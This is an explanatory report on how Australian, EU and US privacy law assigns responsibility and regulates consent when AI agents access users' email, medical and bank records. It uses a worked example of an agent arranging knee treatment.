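# Consent, purpose limitation and revocation when AI agents access personal data

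## How AI agents reach personal records, and the laws that apply

An AI agent is software built on a language model that plans steps towards a goal and uses tools, such as email or a database, to carry them out. An ordinary chatbot can explain a bank statement that someone pastes into it, but an agent can also sign in to the bank, find the statement, spot a wrong charge and write to the shop that made it. In 2026 several large technology companies began to offer such agents to the public, and people now connect them to their mailboxes, medical records and bank accounts.

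Those accounts hold personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person (Australian law says "personal information"). Privacy law in Australia, the European Union and the United States governs how organisations handle it. Legislators wrote most of that law on the assumption that an organisation can say beforehand why it wants the data, ask for agreement where the law requires it, and stop when the person withdraws it. That assumption fits agents poorly because the user, the person on whose behalf the agent acts, supplies only a goal, the software works out which data it needs as it goes, and the data passes through systems that several companies run.

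How badly the laws fit AI agents depends a good deal on how the agents are engineered. The ICO, the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, came to the view that an agent's design, including which data and tools it can reach, affects how UK law applies and how people exercise their rights. The same is true in the three systems compared here, so this section describes the engineering first.

### The parts of an agent

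An AI agent is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text. Other software runs the model in a loop, giving it the user's goal, a list of tools and the results so far. The model produces either a final answer or a request to use a tool. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, says in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) that an agent differs from other software containing a language model because it uses the model to split a task into subtasks.

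Whatever the agent reads in the loop becomes input to the model. If the model runs on another company's servers, as it usually does in consumer products, an email in the user's mailbox goes to those servers as soon as the agent opens it.

An agent connects to other systems through tools, such as a mailbox search, a web browser or a payment service. Navaie's *From Rights to Runtime* describes the standard arrangement, in which the planner, model and memory sit inside a gateway that every outgoing tool call must pass through. Personal data comes in when the agent reads something and goes out when it calls a tool. A tool call discloses data even when the user thinks of it as a lookup. For example, searching a directory of surgeons with a query that mentions a torn ligament discloses the injury to the directory. The AEPD describes such calls as outputs in their own right, which may contain personal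 data even though neither the user nor the organisation running the agent sees them.

Memory is a separate component. A language model retains nothing by itself from one use to the next, so the surrounding software has to store what the agent will need later. Short-term memory lasts for one run of a task. Long-term memory lasts across sessions, and the AEPD's guide divides it into three kinds:

- Semantic memory holds facts, often as a profile of the user that the agent keeps updating: she has private insurance and prefers morning appointments.
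- Episodic memory holds past actions as examples to follow, such as the sequence of steps that got an earlier claim accepted.
- Procedural memory holds working rules, for instance to check the insurer's list of doctors before booking anyone.

When people say that an agent "learns" from its user, they normally mean that its memory grows. The model itself does not change unless the company also uses the data for training, which is a separate decision. Companies also choose what may enter memory. An August entry in Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) for its Claude assistant describes a setting that users must turn on before topics such as health or beliefs can enter memory.

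The system's logs record the text that goes into the model, the text that comes out, and the tools it calls. Engineers need these logs to find faults and investigate attacks. The AEPD calls them a "shadow memory" and warns that when the same model serves many different tasks, its logs collect personal data from all of them in one place, including data about people who have nothing to do with any of the tasks. If an outside company supplies the model, that company holds the collected data.

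Many agents also hand work to sub-agents. One agent plans, and others search, compare prices or fill in forms, each with its own tools. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of thirty experts held in Valencia in March 2026. It points out that different contributors may write or operate the base model, the software that coordinates it, the plugins, the store of user memory and the sub-agents. A user who deals with one brand may therefore be sending data to half a dozen organisations, which makes it harder to tell who bears the legal duties.

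No one can list all of an agent's steps beforehand. The AEPD explains that a small variation, such as a slow reply from one service, can make the agent change its plan, so the same request can lead to different records on different days. The authority attributes this to loose control over particular systems and does not consider it inherent in agents. Tight control, however, removes some of the flexibility people want from an agent.

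### Three ways into an account

An AI agent needs authorisation, the technical grant that lets it into an account, to read a mailbox or a medical file. Authorisation differs from consent, which is a person's legally valid agreement to a particular handling of their data. A grant that works technically may or may not amount to consent.

#### A scoped access token

The tidiest method uses OAuth, an internet standard that lets one service into a user's account at another without handing over her password. It relies on an access token, a digital credential that admits software to an account for a limited time and a limited range of actions. The company that runs the agent (the agent provider) obtains one from the organisation that keeps the records (the record holder) as follows:

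1. The user clicks "connect" in the agent's app, and the app sends her browser to the record holder's own sign-in page.
2. She signs in there, so the agent provider never receives her password.
3. The record holder shows her which app is asking and what it wants to do, for example read her email. She approves or refuses.
4. If she approves, the record holder sends her browser back to the app with a one-time code. The agent provider's server exchanges that code for an access token, and proves its own identity while doing so.
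5. The agent attaches the token to every later request. The record holder checks that the token is still valid and that it covers the request, and only then returns the data.

Access tokens commonly expire within hours, so many services also issue a refresh token, which the agent provider can use to get new access tokens for months without asking the user again. Cancelling all of this access is called revocation.

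A token's scope is the range of data and actions it permits. Record holders define scopes by type of data and type of action, and they tend to define them broadly. For instance, Google's read-only scope for Gmail covers every message in the mailbox, and Google offers no scope limited to messages on one subject, such as a knee problem. But scopes separate reading from writing reasonably well. When Anthropic extended its Microsoft 365 connector in July 2026 from searching email to drafting and sending it, an administrator at the customer's organisation had to approve a larger set of permissions before anyone could use the new functions.

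#### The user's own password or browser session

Many websites do not offer tokens to agents, but an agent can sign in to them as the user. When a person signs in to a website, the site stores a small file, called a cookie, in her browser. The site treats that browser as hers while the cookie is valid, a period called a session. An agent with its own browser can hold a session too.

On 2 December 2026, OpenAI introduced website sign-in for dots, its always-on agents. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) describes how this works, drawing on OpenAI's release notes and help pages. A dot's browser runs on OpenAI's computers. The user approves a login saved in her password manager, and if the manager is 1Password, the model does not see the password. The dot then stays signed in until the session expires or she clears the cookies, so she does not have to approve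 each visit.

Hiding the password from the model protects the password but doesn't limit what the agent can see after login. A session has no scope, so the agent's browser can read or do whatever the user could on the site, subject to any extra checks that the site imposes on all its customers. Most of the restrictions come from the agent provider. According to Xcelcor, OpenAI's pages tell users that they must take over for the most sensitive actions, such as transferring money or changing a password, and that a dot should ask before it pays or books. The record holder enforces the limits when the agent uses a token, but with a session the user depends largely on the agent provider to restrain its own product.

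#### Control of the screen

An agent can also operate the user's computer directly. It receives screenshots and sends back mouse movements and keystrokes. Anthropic opened this to some paying subscribers in March 2026. OpenAI announced a similar function in *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). This function, Computer Use, clicks, types and moves files in the background across the user's apps and browser.

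An agent that controls the user's screen may need no credentials, because it can use accounts the user has already signed in to, such as a patient portal. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, classifies screen control as an indirect way of granting privileges, since the agent can access the same data and perform the same actions as the user. The agent also captures anything else on display, such as an incoming message from a relative. The record holder receives clicks from the customer's usual device and may be unable to tell that software made them.

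### Agents on the market in late 2026

OpenAI launched dots on 29 September 2026. Each dot has its own computer and works across the apps that the user chooses to connect, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). The Japanese version of the launch announcement, OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), gives the number of available apps as more than 4,000. Pro subscribers had dots first. On 2 December, OpenAI extended them to the cheaper Plus plan and to Europe. Regulatory approvals had delayed the European release, according to Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026).

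The tasks OpenAI advertises may require little instruction from the user. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that detects a $300 price drop on a television its user bought some weeks earlier, looks up the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once she approves. To do this, the agent must already be following her purchases, though nobody asked it about the television.

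Anthropic opened a research preview of a comparable product, Claude Duet, on 21 October. Two weeks later it added a beta feature, only for paying US subscribers, that links bank, credit card, loan and investment accounts to Claude. OpenAI has a similar preview for US users, and Tafani's *"Now you can securely connect your financial accounts" to ChatGPT* reproduces its announcement. Earlier in the year, Anthropic partnered with HealthEx, a start-up that gathers a patient's electronic records in one place, to let users connect those records to Claude (Fortune, *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare*, 2026). OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Health only days before.

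Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health* (2026) reports that at the launch, OpenAI executive Fidji Simo described a hospital stay during which a doctor prescribed a standard antibiotic. Simo checked it against the medical history she had stored in ChatGPT, which flagged that the drug could reactivate a dangerous earlier infection. This is a company's own anecdote from a press event, but it explains why people connect their whole medical history rather than only the records that seem relevant.

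Other firms sell agents with similar reach. Meta's Muse agent can enter other apps to send emails and make payments, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Zuckerberg launches 'personal superintelligence' plan, Muse agent*. Google has a workplace Gemini agent that connects to Gmail, which CBS News covered in October in *Google launches Gemini AI workplace agent that can write code*. People can also run OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on their own machines. MK's *Your AI agent will run your errands* surveys several rivals.

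The AEPD's guide ranks these products by how much they do alone. At the lowest level, the agent proposes and the human acts. At the next two, they collaborate, and then the agent acts with the human's approval. At the highest, the agent acts while the human only observes. Dots fall at more than one level because they need approval for payments and bookings, but not to read a site once they have signed in. Ortiz describes an activity view that lets users watch tasks under way and stop or redirect them, but only if they are looking at the time. These safeguards mostly concern what an agent does to the outside world, while privacy law also covers what it reads.

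### One request: "sort out my knee treatment"

A single example can show how the three legal systems compare. A woman with an injured knee tells her agent to "sort out my knee treatment" and goes to work. The agent reads her email, her patient portal and her bank account, books a specialist and files an insurance claim. She lives in Sydney, Madrid or Los Angeles, depending on which legal system is being discussed.

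Here is one plausible run. Another run of the same request might take a different course.

| Step | Likely way in | What the agent reads or sends |
|---|---|---|
| Find the referral in her email | Access token with a scope for reading mail | The referral, and also messages in which her sister discusses her own arthritis |
| Get the scan report from the clinic's portal | Saved login and browser session | The report, and also a prescription for antidepressants |
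| Check in her bank account what she can afford | Linked account in Los Angeles; more likely a saved login in Sydney or Madrid | Her balance, and also monthly payments to a psychologist |
| Book the specialist | The agent's own browser | Sends her name, date of birth and diagnosis |
| File the claim with her insurer | Saved login, or control of her screen | Sends the scan report, the invoice and her bank details |

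Much of this is sensitive data, which the law gives extra protection, and the agent found some of it without looking for it. The sister is a third party whose data is in the records, but she has no dealings with the agent and no one has consulted her.

### Australia, the European Union and the United States

In Australia the main statute is the Privacy Act 1988, whose thirteen Australian Privacy Principles (APPs) cover the collection, use, disclosure, security and correction of personal information. The APPs bind federal agencies, businesses with a turnover above A$3 million a year and some smaller ones, including private health services. They also apply to foreign companies that do business in Australia. An organisation generally needs consent to collect health information. If the Sydney user's clinic belongs to a public hospital, New South Wales law governs it instead. The Office of the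 Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) enforces the Privacy Act. It investigates complaints and can ask the courts for civil penalties. Since June 2025 individuals have also been able to sue over serious invasions of privacy. Bank data is also covered by the Consumer Data Right, which lets a customer direct her bank to send her data to an accredited business. The competition regulator, the ACCC, accredits those businesses and enforces the scheme jointly with the OAIC. An agent that signs in with the user's banking password operates outside the scheme.

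The European Union has one general law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in all member states since May 2018 and also covers companies elsewhere that offer services to people in the Union. Navaie counts seven principles in it, including purpose limitation (an organisation may not use data collected for one purpose for another unless the law allows it) and data minimisation (an organisation may process only the data it needs). The main duties fall on the controller, the party that decides why and how to process the data; a processor handles data on the controller's behalf. Before processing data, a controller needs one of six legal grounds, of which consent is only one. For health data, it must also meet one of a short list of exceptions, such as explicit consent. The GDPR does not cover purely personal or household activity. The AEPD also excluded domestic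 use of agents from its guide, though it noted that such use may still raise compliance questions. The guide's advice to organisations therefore applies to the Madrid user's situation only by analogy. Each country has its own enforcer, which in Madrid is the AEPD. For a company active in several countries, the authority where it has its main European establishment takes the lead. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

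The United States has no general federal privacy statute. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fills part of the gap because it can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. For example, Fortune reported OpenAI's statement that it would not train its models on personal medical data, and the FTC can treat breaking such a promise as deception. Other federal laws cover particular sectors. The health privacy law HIPAA, enforced by the Department of Health and Human Services, binds most clinics, health insurers and the companies that work for them. It generally stops protecting a record once the patient has sent it to an app she chose, so a scan report can lose that protection on its way from the clinic to the agent. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act covers banks, and the FTC and the banking regulators enforce it. States also have privacy laws. The California Consumer Privacy Act gives residents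 rights to see, correct and delete the data that larger businesses hold about them and to limit some uses of it. The California Privacy Protection Agency and the state's attorney general share enforcement. More than a dozen other states have general privacy statutes, so the Los Angeles user's rights against the same agent provider would change if she moved to one of them.

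## Who is legally responsible for an agent's data use

Privacy laws bind people and organisations, so an AI agent cannot owe anyone a duty under them. The GDPR binds people, companies, public authorities and similar bodies, the Australian Privacy Act binds agencies and organisations, and the California Consumer Privacy Act binds businesses. In *Data protection and privacy risks*, the United Kingdom's regulator, the ICO, expects that some organisations will try to blame an agent for errors, but still considers those organisations responsible. Air Canada tried something similar in 2024, when it suggested to a Canadian tribunal that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the tribunal made the airline pay.

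The duties therefore fall on the people and companies around the agent. Under EU law, responsibility depends mostly on which of them decides how the data is used, and under Australian law, on which of them holds it. In the United States, it depends heavily on the kind of company involved.

### Controllers and processors in the EU

The controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor follows the controller's instructions. The European Commission explains that companies that make those decisions together are joint controllers and must agree on who handles which duties. A controller needs a legal ground for the processing, must tell people about it, and must answer their requests to see or delete their data. A processor has narrower duties, mostly concerning security, record-keeping and following the controller's instructions.

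A contract cannot settle who is the controller and who is the processor if the facts contradict it. Fox Rothschild's *EDPB Controller-Processor Guidelines* summarises advice from a German state regulator, which adds that one company can be a controller for some processing and a processor for the rest. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, sets out the test in *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021). Processors may make some practical choices, such as which software to use, but the controller has to decide the "essential means". The National Law Review, writing about the 2020 draft, lists these as which data to process, whose data it is, who gets access and when to delete it.

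Spain's AEPD applied these rules to agents in February 2026. It treats an agent as a means of processing, like any other system a controller might choose, and advises controllers to imagine people doing the same work. For example, an agent might find a business trip in an employee's diary and book the train and hotel. An office assistant could do that, or the employer could hire a travel agency, which would be a processor. The AEPD therefore considers a company that supplies the whole agent as a service to be a processor too, to the extent that it handles data for the employer's purpose.

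Agents also call on many outside services, and the role of each depends on what the agent sends it and why. The AEPD works through these cases:

- **Looking up impersonal facts.** The agent checks opening hours or a share price, and the service cannot link the request to a particular user. The service has no role under the GDPR.
- **Sending out impersonal material.** The agent has a text translated or analysed. The service again has no role, unless it links the text to a user in order to do the job, for instance by saving the context of her earlier requests. In that case it is a processor.
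- **Sending out personal data for the same kind of work.** The service is a processor. Many calls to an outside language model belong here.
- **Fetching personal data from an organisation that keeps it for its own reasons.** When an employer's agent collects an employee's billing details from a car rental agency, both the employer and the agency are controllers.
- **Delivering personal data to an organisation that will use it for its own ends.** A health facility's agent sends an insurer the costs of a patient's treatment. Both are controllers, as they would be if a clerk had sent the figures.

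A translation service and an insurer may receive the same medical report but have different roles. The translator uses the report only to do a job for the controller, while the insurer uses it for its own purpose, to decide whether to pay a claim.

If a translation service, or the agent provider itself, starts to use the data for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that use whatever its contract calls it, as Bird & Bird's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on controllers and processors* explains. For example, Sweden's regulator starts from the position that a provider is a controller if it fine-tunes a model on personal data on its own initiative, according to GDPR Register, a compliance software vendor. The AEPD also worries that agents could create new legal relationships that nobody at the controller knows about by accepting terms or granting consents while browsing.

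These definitions may change because the EU is revising the GDPR. Member state governments agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but it is not yet law.

### Private users and the household exemption

The AEPD's guide excludes domestic use, so its cases do not establish who is responsible when the woman in Madrid asks her own agent to arrange her knee treatment.

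The GDPR does not apply to what an individual does "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Its preamble gives correspondence, address books and social networking as examples, in a passage that gdpr-info.eu reprints as *Recital 18 Not Applicable to Personal or Household Activities*. A connection with professional or commercial activity rules the exemption out. So does making the data public, according to the Irish regulator's *What is the household exemption?*

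The EU's Court of Justice has read the exemption narrowly. In 2003 it ruled that the exemption did not cover Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish parish volunteer who had posted details about her colleagues on a web page, including one colleague's foot injury. In 2014 it ruled the same way on a man whose home security camera also filmed the street. Van de Sloot writes in *Home is where the heart is* that lawmakers created the exemption partly because they thought household activities were unlikely to do much harm. That is harder to assume when an individual can have software search years of other people's messages.

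Even on a narrow reading, the exemption probably covers the woman in Madrid. She is dealing with her own treatment and insurance, and her sister's messages are ordinary correspondence. The exemption would be less likely to apply if she connected her work mailbox or let the agent publish what it found.

Her exemption does not extend to the agent provider. Under Recital 18, the GDPR still applies to "controllers or processors which provide the means" for household processing. This leaves open whether the provider is a controller or a processor. If it were only a processor, it would be working for a user who has no duties under the GDPR, so nobody would need a legal ground for reading the sister's messages or have to tell her about it. The more convincing view is that the provider is a controller at least for what it decides itself, such as what goes into memory, how long logs are kept and whether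 to train on the data. OpenAI and Anthropic do not really contest this. Their privacy policies for European consumers name Irish subsidiaries as controllers, and both companies offer processor terms to business customers.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead regulator for several of these companies, also holds them to duties of their own. In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, it reported that several companies had planned to train models on private messages their agents could access. The regulator told them this would breach the GDPR, and they committed not to do it. The statement covers only training and does not classify the companies as controllers or processors for the rest of an agent's work.

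The GDPR still leaves a gap for agents that run entirely on the user's own machine. If a user installs an open-source agent with a local model, she is exempt and the developer never receives her data, so it is hard to find anyone with GDPR duties for what the agent reads. If she connects the agent to a hosted model, the company that hosts the model does have duties.

### Who the Australian Privacy Act binds

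Australia's Privacy Act imposes duties on the organisations it covers when they collect personal information, and further duties while they hold it. An organisation holds information if it possesses or controls a record containing it. Australian law does not divide companies into controllers and processors, and several companies can hold the same information. If the Sydney user's agent copies an email into its memory and the model supplier keeps the email in its logs, the company that runs the agent and the model supplier are both responsible for it. The user is not, because the Act exempts individuals who handle information for their personal, family or household affairs.

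The larger gap is the small-business exemption, for annual turnovers of A$3 million or less. The main exceptions are businesses that:

- provide a health service and hold health information
- buy or sell personal information without the consent of the people concerned
- work under a contract with the federal government
- belong to a larger group that the Act covers
- hold accreditation under the Consumer Data Right, for personal information outside that scheme, which has its own privacy safeguards.

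The health exception extends well beyond clinics, because the Act's definition of a health service includes recording a person's health in order to manage it. A small start-up that sells an agent for managing medical treatment is probably covered, while one of the same size that sells a general email agent may well be exempt, even though its agent reads the same scan reports.

Reforms so far, including the 2024 amendments, have left the small-business exemption in place, although the government agreed in principle in 2023 that it should go. On 31 August 2026 the government released a further draft bill for consultation, which the Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Reform* (2026) describes as still subject to government consideration. The department's overview does not mention the exemption. Ford, in *Australia publishes initial proposals for second wave of Privacy Act reforms*, does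 not mention it either, and considers the most significant proposal to be a requirement that organisations handle data in an objectively fair and reasonable way. Rijo (2026), in *Australia would force ad tech to get consent before sharing pixels*, reports that the draft would also add a size threshold, with a new duty to erase data applying to platforms above A$500 million. In late November, Dynamic Business' *Let's talk* still told small firms that their position depended on their revenue, their industry and the type of data they handle.

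The Act covers an overseas provider that carries on business in Australia. Until Parliament removed the condition in December 2022, the provider also had to collect or hold the information there. A company can carry on business in Australia without an office there. In 2022 the Full Federal Court accepted, at a preliminary stage of a case against Facebook, that placing cookies on Australian users' devices could amount to carrying on business. The Act therefore probably applies to a company that sells agent subscriptions to Australians, unless its turnover is small enough for the exemption.

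### Businesses, service providers and the HIPAA gap in the United States

California's privacy statute makes a distinction much like the European one. A "business" is a for-profit company that decides why and how data is processed and meets one of several size tests, such as annual revenue above roughly $26.6 million. A "service provider" processes data for a business under a written contract that forbids it to sell the data and tightly limits its use of the data for its own purposes. A company without such a contract is not a service provider, even if its role is subordinate.

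Under California's privacy statute, an agent provider hired by a Los Angeles law firm can be the firm's service provider. It cannot have that role when the woman with the injured knee subscribes for herself, because she is a consumer, not a business. If the provider is large enough, it is itself a business under the statute. The statute does not apply to records that HIPAA covers, so which records it covers depends partly on where HIPAA's coverage ends.

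HIPAA applies to certain organisations, including the contractors of clinics and health insurers (called business associates), not to health data itself. While the clinic holds the woman's scan report, HIPAA protects it. She has a right to a copy and can have the clinic send it to an app of her choice. The clinic generally may not refuse because it dislikes the app's privacy policy. If the app's maker works for her and not for the clinic, it is not a covered organisation or a business associate, so HIPAA does not protect the copy it receives. The same is true if the agent downloads the report with her portal password.

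HIPAA still protects the clinic's original record, and it also covers the health insurer's copy when the agent files the claim, but it does not cover the copy in the agent's memory. If the clinic had supplied the agent to its patients, HIPAA would cover that copy too, because the agent provider would be working for the clinic as a business associate.

The FTC can still act against the agent provider. It has general power over unfair or deceptive practices, and it enforces the Health Breach Notification Rule, which applies to personal health records outside HIPAA. Since 2024 the rule has made clear that a breach includes a company's own unauthorised disclosure, and a company that fails to report a breach can be fined. In 2023 the FTC used both powers against GoodRx, a prescription discount service that had passed users' health data to Facebook and Google despite promising not to. GoodRx agreed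 to pay $1.5 million.

The rule covers electronic records that can draw health information from several sources and are mainly for the individual's use. An agent that combines a patient portal with a mailbox seems to fit, especially if it has a dedicated health feature. But the FTC's powers are not equivalent to HIPAA. They give the woman no general right to sue and do not require the provider to limit itself to the records it needs.

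California's medical confidentiality law fills some of the gap. It treats a company as a health care provider if the company offers software designed to maintain medical information so that people can manage their own care. A health records app fits that description more easily than a general agent that happens to open a scan report.

### Responsibility in the knee-treatment example

The table assumes that the woman subscribes to the agent herself and that the agent provider rents its language model from another company.

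| Party | Sydney | Madrid | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Exempt, because these are her personal affairs | Probably exempt, as a household activity | No duties, because she is not a business |
| Agent provider | Privacy Act applies if it does business in Australia, unless it is an exempt small business | Controller for what it decides itself, and probably for the task as a whole | A "business" under California law if large enough; answers to the FTC; outside HIPAA |
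| Model supplier | Same test as the agent provider, because it holds data too | Processor, unless it uses the data for its own purposes | Service provider, if its contract meets California's terms |
| Clinic | Privacy Act at any turnover if private; state law if part of a public hospital | Controller | HIPAA |
| Bank | Privacy Act | Controller | Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act |
| Health insurer | Privacy Act | Controller | HIPAA |

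### Can a provider determine purposes that the agent works out for itself?

The agent provider in Madrid is the least certain entry in the table. It could argue that it never determined why the agent read the woman's bank records. She asked for help with her knee, the model inferred that her balance was relevant, and no employee chose that step or could have predicted it. The law firm Bristows considers it unclear whether the controller is the developer that designed the agent or the party that set the task, and what follows if another agent set the task.

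The argument has little force in Australia, because a company that holds the information has duties regardless of who chose the purpose. It matters more under the GDPR and under California's statute, which uses similar wording.

The Court of Justice rejected a similar argument in *Google Spain* in 2014. Google argued that its search engine did not distinguish personal data from other information on the web, and that it had no control over what the pages contained. The court held that Google was the controller for its indexing because it had decided to run the search engine and determined how it would work. An agent provider is in a similar position because it decided to offer a service that searches people's accounts for whatever a task seems to need, and chose whether the agent must ask before opening a bank account. Leaving the choice of data to the model is also a decision about which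 data to process. Inside Privacy similarly reads the AEPD's guidance as meaning that the law attributes an agent's processing to the organisation that deploys the agent and determines the purposes and essential means of the processing.

Still, the provider is not the only one deciding, because the woman, not the provider, chose the goal of making an insurance claim. Bristows suggests that regulators may find joint control between developers, deployers and any intermediaries, as they did in online advertising, and remarks that this would avoid having to answer the question. For a private user, joint control would change little in practice, because the household exemption would free her from the duties and leave them with the provider.

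The provider has a better case for being a processor when its customer is an organisation. If a clinic deploys an agent to book appointments and restricts it to the appointment calendar, the clinic has decided which data the agent uses, and the provider can reasonably call itself a processor. If the clinic instead connects all its records and leaves the agent to choose among them, that claim is weaker, and the provider can end up with more responsibility. The National Law Review notes that regulators may treat a processor as a controller if it determines the type of data to process, and here the choice would come from software that the provider designed and runs.

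## What counts as valid consent to an agent's access

An agent provider that is responsible for what its agent reads needs a lawful reason to read it. The user's consent can be that reason, but it must meet legal conditions that a click or an instruction may not satisfy. The woman with the injured knee connected her accounts herself and asked for help, and that may not be enough. For much of her data the provider doesn't need consent, and whether her consent is valid matters most for her health data.

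### Four acts that can pass for consent

A user does several things on the way to handing over her data, and people tend to call all of them consent.

| Act | In the knee example | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructing the agent | She types "sort out my knee treatment" | The goal | Which data the agent may read and who may receive it |
| Approving an account connection | She clicks "approve" on her email service's page | Which software gets in, and with what scope | What the agent provider does with the data afterwards |
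| Clicking a permission prompt | The agent asks to open her bank account and she clicks "allow" | Whether one action goes ahead | Whether the provider may store or reuse what the agent finds |
| Consenting in law | The provider explains which health data it wants and why, and she agrees | Whether the provider may rely on her agreement | Whether the agent has technical access |

One click can give both legal consent and technical access if the connection screen names the agent provider, its purposes and the health data involved. Many screens fall short because they are written by the record holder, who knows the token's scope but not the agent provider's plans. Timing is also a problem, because the user usually approves the connection before she has a particular task in mind, so the purpose is still vague. Her later instruction has a much clearer purpose, but nobody explains anything to her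 before she gives it.

### Consent in the European Union

Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, made through a statement or a clear affirmative action. In 2019 the Court of Justice ruled against Planet49, which ran an online lottery and had ticked a cookie consent box for its users in advance. Leaving a box ticked is not consent, because nobody can tell whether the user noticed it.

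Article 7 adds further conditions:

- The controller must be able to prove that the person consented.
- A written request for consent must stand apart from other matters and use plain language.
- The person may withdraw at any time, as easily as she consented.
- Anyone judging whether consent was free must consider whether the company made its service conditional on data it did not need.

Article 9(2)(a) of the GDPR requires consent to be explicit for health data and other sensitive data. The GDPR does not define "explicit", but the EDPB's 2020 guidelines on consent interpret it as requiring an express statement, such as a signed form or a ticked box beside a sentence of agreement.

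The agent provider in Madrid often does not need consent to process ordinary data, because the GDPR also allows processing that is necessary to perform a contract with the person concerned. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the Court of Justice read that ground strictly, requiring the processing to be objectively indispensable to the contract. An agent can hardly find a referral without searching the mailbox, so the ground plausibly covers that search, at least for the user's own ordinary data.

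Health data has no general contract exception. The exception for medical care covers professionals who owe a duty of secrecy, which an agent provider normally does not. That leaves explicit consent as the provider's realistic option, and the provider needs it for more than the scan report. In the Meta case, the court held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data in bulk and cannot separate them, the stricter rule applies if even one item is sensitive. A year earlier, it had ruled that data can be sensitive if it reveals a protected fact indirectly, as monthly payments to a psychologist might. On this reading, an agent provider that copies a whole mailbox or bank history will nearly always need explicit consent.

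The EU's planned revision of the GDPR could reduce the role of consent for ordinary data. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that member state governments want the law to explicitly allow companies to develop and operate AI systems on the basis of legitimate interest. This basis lets a company process data for its own reasons unless the person's interests outweigh them. It does not by itself satisfy the separate rule for health data.

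### Consent in Australia

Australia's Privacy Act defines consent only as "express consent or implied consent". The OAIC's guidelines add that the person must be adequately informed, agree voluntarily, and be capable of understanding and communicating their decision, and that the consent must be current and specific. The government agreed in principle in 2023 to put similar elements into the Act, but Parliament has not yet done so.

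An organisation can infer consent from someone's conduct if the inference is reasonable. For sensitive data, the OAIC advises seeking express consent. It took the same approach to data scraped from the web in its 2024 guidance on training AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *OAIC's Dual AI Guidelines Set New Standards for Privacy Protection in Australia*. The convenience chain 7-Eleven had captured customers' faces on tablets while they filled in feedback surveys. In a 2021 decision against the company, the OAIC did not accept that using a tablet implied consent to facial recognition.

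Organisations can collect ordinary personal information without consent if it is reasonably necessary for their activities, but collecting health information generally requires both necessity and consent. The agent provider in Sydney could argue that a request for help with a knee problem implies consent to collecting the scan report. It would have a much weaker case for collecting the antidepressant prescription on the same portal.

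The Consumer Data Right has stricter rules for bank data. Consent must be express, voluntary, informed, specific as to purpose, limited in time and easy to withdraw, and an individual's consent lasts at most twelve months. These rules don't apply to a provider whose agent signs in with the user's banking password outside the scheme, even though that method is less secure.

### Consent in the United States

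California's privacy statute defines consent with the same four adjectives as the GDPR and also requires that the consumer agree to a "narrowly defined particular purpose". Accepting broad terms of use does not count as consent, and neither does closing or hovering over a piece of content. Agreement obtained through dark patterns, which are interface designs that subvert or impair people's choices, does not count either.

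This strict definition rarely applies because the statute seldom requires consent. Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) contrast California's opt-out model with the European opt-in model in *From Clicks to Consensus*. A business in California can usually collect data after giving notice, and the consumer can then opt out of its sale or limit some uses of sensitive data. The business needs consent mainly to use data for purposes that consumers would not reasonably expect, to sell children's data, and to resume sales after someone has opted out. The agent provider in Los Angeles can probably read the scan report without consent in this sense, if doing so is reasonably necessary and proportionate to the task.

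HIPAA has its own form of consent, called an authorisation. The patient signs a document that describes the information, names who may disclose it and who may receive it, gives the purpose and sets an expiry date or event. It must also warn her that the recipient may pass the information on. A clinic needs an authorisation to send her records to an employer, for example, but not to share them for treatment or payment. It also doesn't need one to send them to an app at the patient's request, so the woman in Los Angeles can pass her whole medical history to an agent without seeing the warnings on the form.

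Under the FTC's traditional approach, known as notice and choice, a company tells people what it does with their data, they decide whether to use the service, and the FTC acts if the company breaks its word. The FTC Act doesn't define consent, so the agency defines it in its settlements. Its order against GoodRx requires the company to get "affirmative express consent" before sharing health information with third parties for purposes other than advertising, and bans sharing it for most advertising.

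### Specific consent when nobody knows the steps

The GDPR ties consent to purposes, so consent can be valid even if the user does not know every step the agent will take. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) explain in *Can AI be Consentful?* that Recital 32 lets one consent cover all processing for a single purpose, but requires consent to each purpose if there are several. Whether the agent looks in the mailbox or the patient portal first need not affect the consent's validity.

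The purpose must be definite. "Book a knee specialist and claim the cost from my insurer" probably qualifies. "Sort out my knee treatment" is less certain, because it is unclear whether that includes checking what the user can afford. "Help me with everyday tasks", which is roughly what someone agrees to when first connecting a mailbox, is too vague for explicit consent to the use of health data. The OAIC similarly tells organisations not to seek consent for undefined future uses, and California's wording is at least as demanding.

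Some lawyers think agents make this kind of consent unworkable. The National Law Review's *When 'Agentic AI' Meets Data Protection Laws* (2026) argues that declaring in advance what data an agent will use risks becoming a legal fiction, because the agent decides what is relevant as it goes. Its example is an agent that starts by counting steps from a fitness tracker and later infers burnout or a heart condition. The article also reports the opposite view, that a controller can declare a broad objective at the outset and existing law is adequate. Pistilli and Trevelin argue similarly that, with generative AI, people can agree to an initial use of their data but cannot meaningfully agree to outputs that nobody can foresee.

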